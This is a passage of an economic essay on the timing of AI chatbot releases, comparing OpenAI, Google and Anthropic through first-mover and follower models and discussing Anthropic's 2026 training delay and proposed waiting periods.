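Google described one chatbot, Meena, in January 2020 and announced another, LaMDA, in May 2021. It kept Meena private because of unsolved problems with safety and bias, and before ChatGPT it let only limited groups try LaMDA. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told staff that a chatbot's wrong answers would harm Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google also had the same reason to wait as an incumbent in the 1995 model, because chatbots could threaten its search advertising, which earned about $162 billion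 that year.

Anthropic explained its own delay in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up progress across the field. It began to offer Claude once Claude was less far ahead of the systems already public. By contrast, a follower in the timing models waits so that its product will be further ahead of the leader's.

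OpenAI also held back its GPT-4 model, which finished training in August 2022, and tested it for about seven months before releasing it. ChatGPT ran on an older, weaker model, and OpenAI warned users that it sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded right. According to *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (The New York Times, 2023), OpenAI's executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, so their staff prepared ChatGPT in about two weeks. The executives also hoped that users' reactions would help them improve GPT-4.

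OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 looks a lot like preemption, since OpenAI released a weaker product early for fear of a rival. But its rivals were holding back. Anthropic didn't publish its reasons for doing so until March 2023, too late to reassure OpenAI. A careful developer that waits in secret accepts the disadvantages of waiting without making its rivals any less hurried.

In the models where each firm releases once, the follower can take its time after the leader's launch. Google instead announced its chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. Anthropic began selling Claude that month, on the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

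### Who gained

OpenAI gained first. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The companies' own revenue figures, which scale up recent sales to a full year, show how the gap changed afterwards:

| End of year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | about $0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $6 billion | about $1 billion |
| 2025 | over $20 billion | about $9 billion |

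OpenAI's revenue was about twenty times Anthropic's at the end of 2023 and a little over twice as large two years later. Anthropic gained most among businesses. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language models rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its estimates deserve some caution.

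Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, the largest on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading.

Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022 and has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world, but the delay probably didn't cause this. In a maturation equilibrium, the follower enters with the better product, but the first Claude was no better than what OpenAI was selling by the time it was released. Most of Anthropic's growth came after 2023, from models it developed long after the delay ended.

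ChatGPT also helped its rivals by showing that people wanted chatbots. Investors then put far more money into the field. Amazon, for example, agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic benefited from coming second in this way, but it might have attracted as much money or more if Claude had been the first success.

Other late entrants did worse. Inflection, a start-up that launched its chatbot in May 2023, lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft less than a year later. Judging late entry by Anthropic alone would repeat the survivor bias that Golder and Tellis found in studies of pioneers. Despite their revenue, both OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than they earned in the years the table covers.

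Amodei describes caution as costly, writing that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead to keep to its mission. He may be right that this was worthwhile, but a firm with a second-mover advantage would have gained revenue by waiting.

### What business buyers pay for

Two months before the delay, Amodei (2026) wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic wanted to get AI companies to compete on safety. Such competition rewards a careful developer only if buyers value safety and can recognize it.

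They have good reason to value reliability. Suppose a company pays $c$ each time a model attempts a task, an employee's check costs $h$, and the attempt succeeds with probability $p$. If the employee catches every failure and the model tries again, a finished task costs on average

$$\frac{c+h}{p}.$$

If checking each attempt costs $h=20$ dollars in employees' time, a model that charges 1 dollar per attempt and succeeds 80 percent of the time costs the company 26.25 dollars per finished task. The company would pay up to 3.63 dollars per attempt for a model that succeeds 90 percent of the time, because employees would have fewer attempts to check. If checking were free, it would pay only up to 1.13 dollars. Reliability can therefore earn a large premium where people still check the results, and a larger one where an unnoticed error would be expensive.

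The survey evidence is harder to interpret. Menlo attributed much of Anthropic's success to programming, where it estimated the company's share at 54 percent. Programmers may prefer Claude because it makes fewer mistakes, because it can do harder tasks or because it works well with their tools. None of these reasons would be evidence that buyers pay for protection against a cyberattack on someone else.

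A buyer can measure a model's ordinary reliability by trying it on the buyer's own work, but rare failures are much harder to find. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails seriously in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses, a buyer would have to see about 30,000 uses without a serious failure, and those uses would have to resemble the model's later use. Few customers can do this, so they depend on the developer or an outside evaluator.

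METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the confidential details could help its rivals move faster. Customers can trust METR's judgment without seeing the evidence, but they can't easily compare the safety of two developers if only one has admitted evaluators. Amodei wants every leading developer to admit evaluators and give them roughly the access of an employee.

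Caution may also help a developer hire. Amodei reports that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The timing models leave out the hiring benefit. If care attracts better researchers, it makes quality cheaper to develop, and a careful developer could recover some of its costs without charging customers more. But Amodei adds that the influence on other companies is strongest when Anthropic leads, which gives a careful developer a reason to stay ahead.

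### The cost of changing models

Switching models can be as simple as sending the same requests to a different company, and many businesses already use several models. In *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (2025), the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that 37 percent of the companies it surveyed used five or more, up from 29 percent a year earlier.

It also found that switching models becomes harder when a model carries out long tasks as an agent. A company writes instructions, checks and safeguards around one model's habits, and a new model may need different ones. A small loss at each of many steps can spoil the final result, so the company has to retest the whole process.

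In another survey in mid-2025, Menlo found that 11 percent of companies had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. The low rate of switching may reflect lock-in, but some customers may have stayed because their supplier soon matched whatever its rivals offered.

The shift in business spending between 2023 and 2025 shows that OpenAI's early customers didn't secure the market for it. But much of that shift could have come from new spending, as with the late drugs that won patients' first prescriptions. It therefore doesn't show that lock-in was within the limits of 5 to 14 percent calculated earlier for costly development.

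Loyalty to one supplier also has limited appeal when prices can fall so fast, as Martindale (2026) remarks in *The price of AI is crashing*. A buyer that signs a long contract may soon be paying several times the market price. Individual users are probably more loyal, since they seldom compare prices and a chatbot that remembers their earlier conversations is more useful than a new one.

### User data and faster research

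Data from early use may have helped OpenAI after 2022, but any lead it provided didn't last. By Amodei's account, the leading American companies were still rarely more than a few months apart in November 2026.

A research advantage may matter more, because developers now use their models to build the next ones. According to ABC News, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

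A company gets this advantage by using a model internally, which it can do before selling it. A developer that delays only the release gives up sales and some user feedback, but its researchers can use the finished model in the meantime, so its next model need not be late.

Delaying a release does less for safety if the developer keeps using the model internally. The delay can keep a dangerous tool away from criminals, but the model can still go wrong inside the company or speed up the development of a more dangerous successor. To reduce those risks, the developer has to delay its own use of the model as well, which means it gives up part of the research advantage from using it.

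### How long a developer can wait

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tracked progress for METR using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do the task. They found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that those of public models now reach up to 27 hours.

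Prices are falling just as quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests falls by 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66 percent a quarter. They suggest that competition and better technology soon remove the premium that developers can charge for a new level of performance.

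These rates imply the following changes while a developer waits:

| Wait | Growth in time horizons at the frontier | Fall in the price of a given performance, on average | Fall in the price of newly reached performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| 6 weeks | 30% | 25% | 39% |
| 3 months | 78% | 47% | 66% |

A developer that finishes a model and leaves it unchanged for three months would therefore enter a market where the same performance sells for about a third of its earlier price. A developer that keeps improving the model can avoid much of this loss. The cost of running the model may also fall during the wait, so profit may not fall as fast as price.

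In the 1995 model's worked example, the best lag is $1/\rho$ years, where $\rho$ is the discount rate. The figures also give a rough estimate of this lag if $\rho$ also accounts for products going out of date. A 13-fold yearly fall in price corresponds to a continuous rate of about 256 percent a year. Adding an ordinary discount rate of 10 percent gives a lag of four and a half months. Prices fall faster for new levels of performance, and using that rate gives a lag of just under three months.

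So a follower in AI might sensibly wait a few months, rather than the ten years in the original example. We can't infer from the pace of progress whether waiting is better than rushing, because in that model $\rho$ changes the length of the wait but not the choice between the two outcomes.

The time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3.

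*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At a stricter standard of 80 percent success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If customers' work resembles this internal research, a developer that delays a release by a few months may lose fewer customers than the test results suggest.

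### Followers with cheaper, weaker models

Many late entrants in AI offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the developer has published the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. These models usually come out some months after the best closed ones, perform somewhat worse and cost much less. Amodei says Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open-weight ones, are rarely more than six to twelve months behind those of American companies.

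R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-known example of a late release. It came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed its o1 model. R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for the same amount of output that cost $60 from OpenAI. By then, OpenAI had announced o1's successor.

This reverses the order in the 1995 model, where the weaker product comes first. The pattern fits process innovation better, since these followers use the extra time to make a known ability cheaper. They can also learn from the leader's launch and sometimes train on the leader's output. But a company that gives away its model weights lets other firms sell the same model, so wide use may not bring it much profit.

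Open-weight followers can make waiting less profitable for a careful developer. Suppose, for example, that a free copy of equal quality appears a fixed time after each closed product goes on sale, and before the next closed product arrives. Buyers' tastes run from zero to $b$, as before.

1. The leader enters with quality $x$ and earns $b^2x/4$ a year until the copy appears. After that it earns nothing.
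2. The follower enters with a lead of $g$ over the free copy. Buyers pay only for that lead, so it earns $b^2g/4$ a year until a copy of its own product appears.
3. The follower's best lag is still $1/\rho$ years, which gives it a lead of $1/\rho$. An unhurried leader would also enter at a quality of $1/\rho$. Both would then earn the same yearly income for the same length of time, but the follower would receive it $1/\rho$ years later.

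Discounting reduces the follower's profit to 37 percent of the leader's, so both firms try to enter early, when quality is only 37 percent of what an unhurried leader would choose. Real copies are usually weaker than the original, which leaves both firms some income and makes the effect smaller.

In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leading companies' models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Leading companies could then compete on price as well as quality. This is only partly reassuring for a careful developer, which would have to keep cutting costs while spending time on safety.

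### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining of its next frontier Claude model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. According to ABC News, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has also moved more than 100 technical employees from work that advances the frontier to projects that include alignment.

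Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so the delay cost it no immediate revenue. Any loss will come when the next model is due, when a rival may have a better one. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't expect a heavy loss. This is weak evidence, because it is a one-day change in a stock that had been trading for eleven days.

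Anthropic's six-week delay probably slows dangerous AI very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and a training run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers have found by then.

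Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that would make future models more capable. He proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all leading developers. Two analyses using the AI Futures Project's model estimate the effects of such waits if they continued throughout the period of rapid progress. The first two columns of estimates come from Lifland, and the last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

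| Wait before using a new model in research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The wait repeats with every new model, so it has more effect than a single six-week delay. The effect is still modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

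Only a delay in release, not in training, resembles the follower's wait in the timing models. Anthropic delayed the release of the first Claude, and Amodei announced in November that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A company that delays training can improve its methods, but it has no new model to study for faults or use in research, so it risks falling behind in quality.

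Outsiders may also struggle to recognize a training delay. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Rivals have the same difficulty, and they are unlikely to slow down in response to a pause they can't distinguish from ordinary scheduling.

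People in the industry don't appear to expect a company to make up what it loses by waiting. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support tools for slowing AI development internationally. They wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei likewise argued in September that coordination would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

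They also want much more time than a follower's best lag of a few months. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require international coordination.
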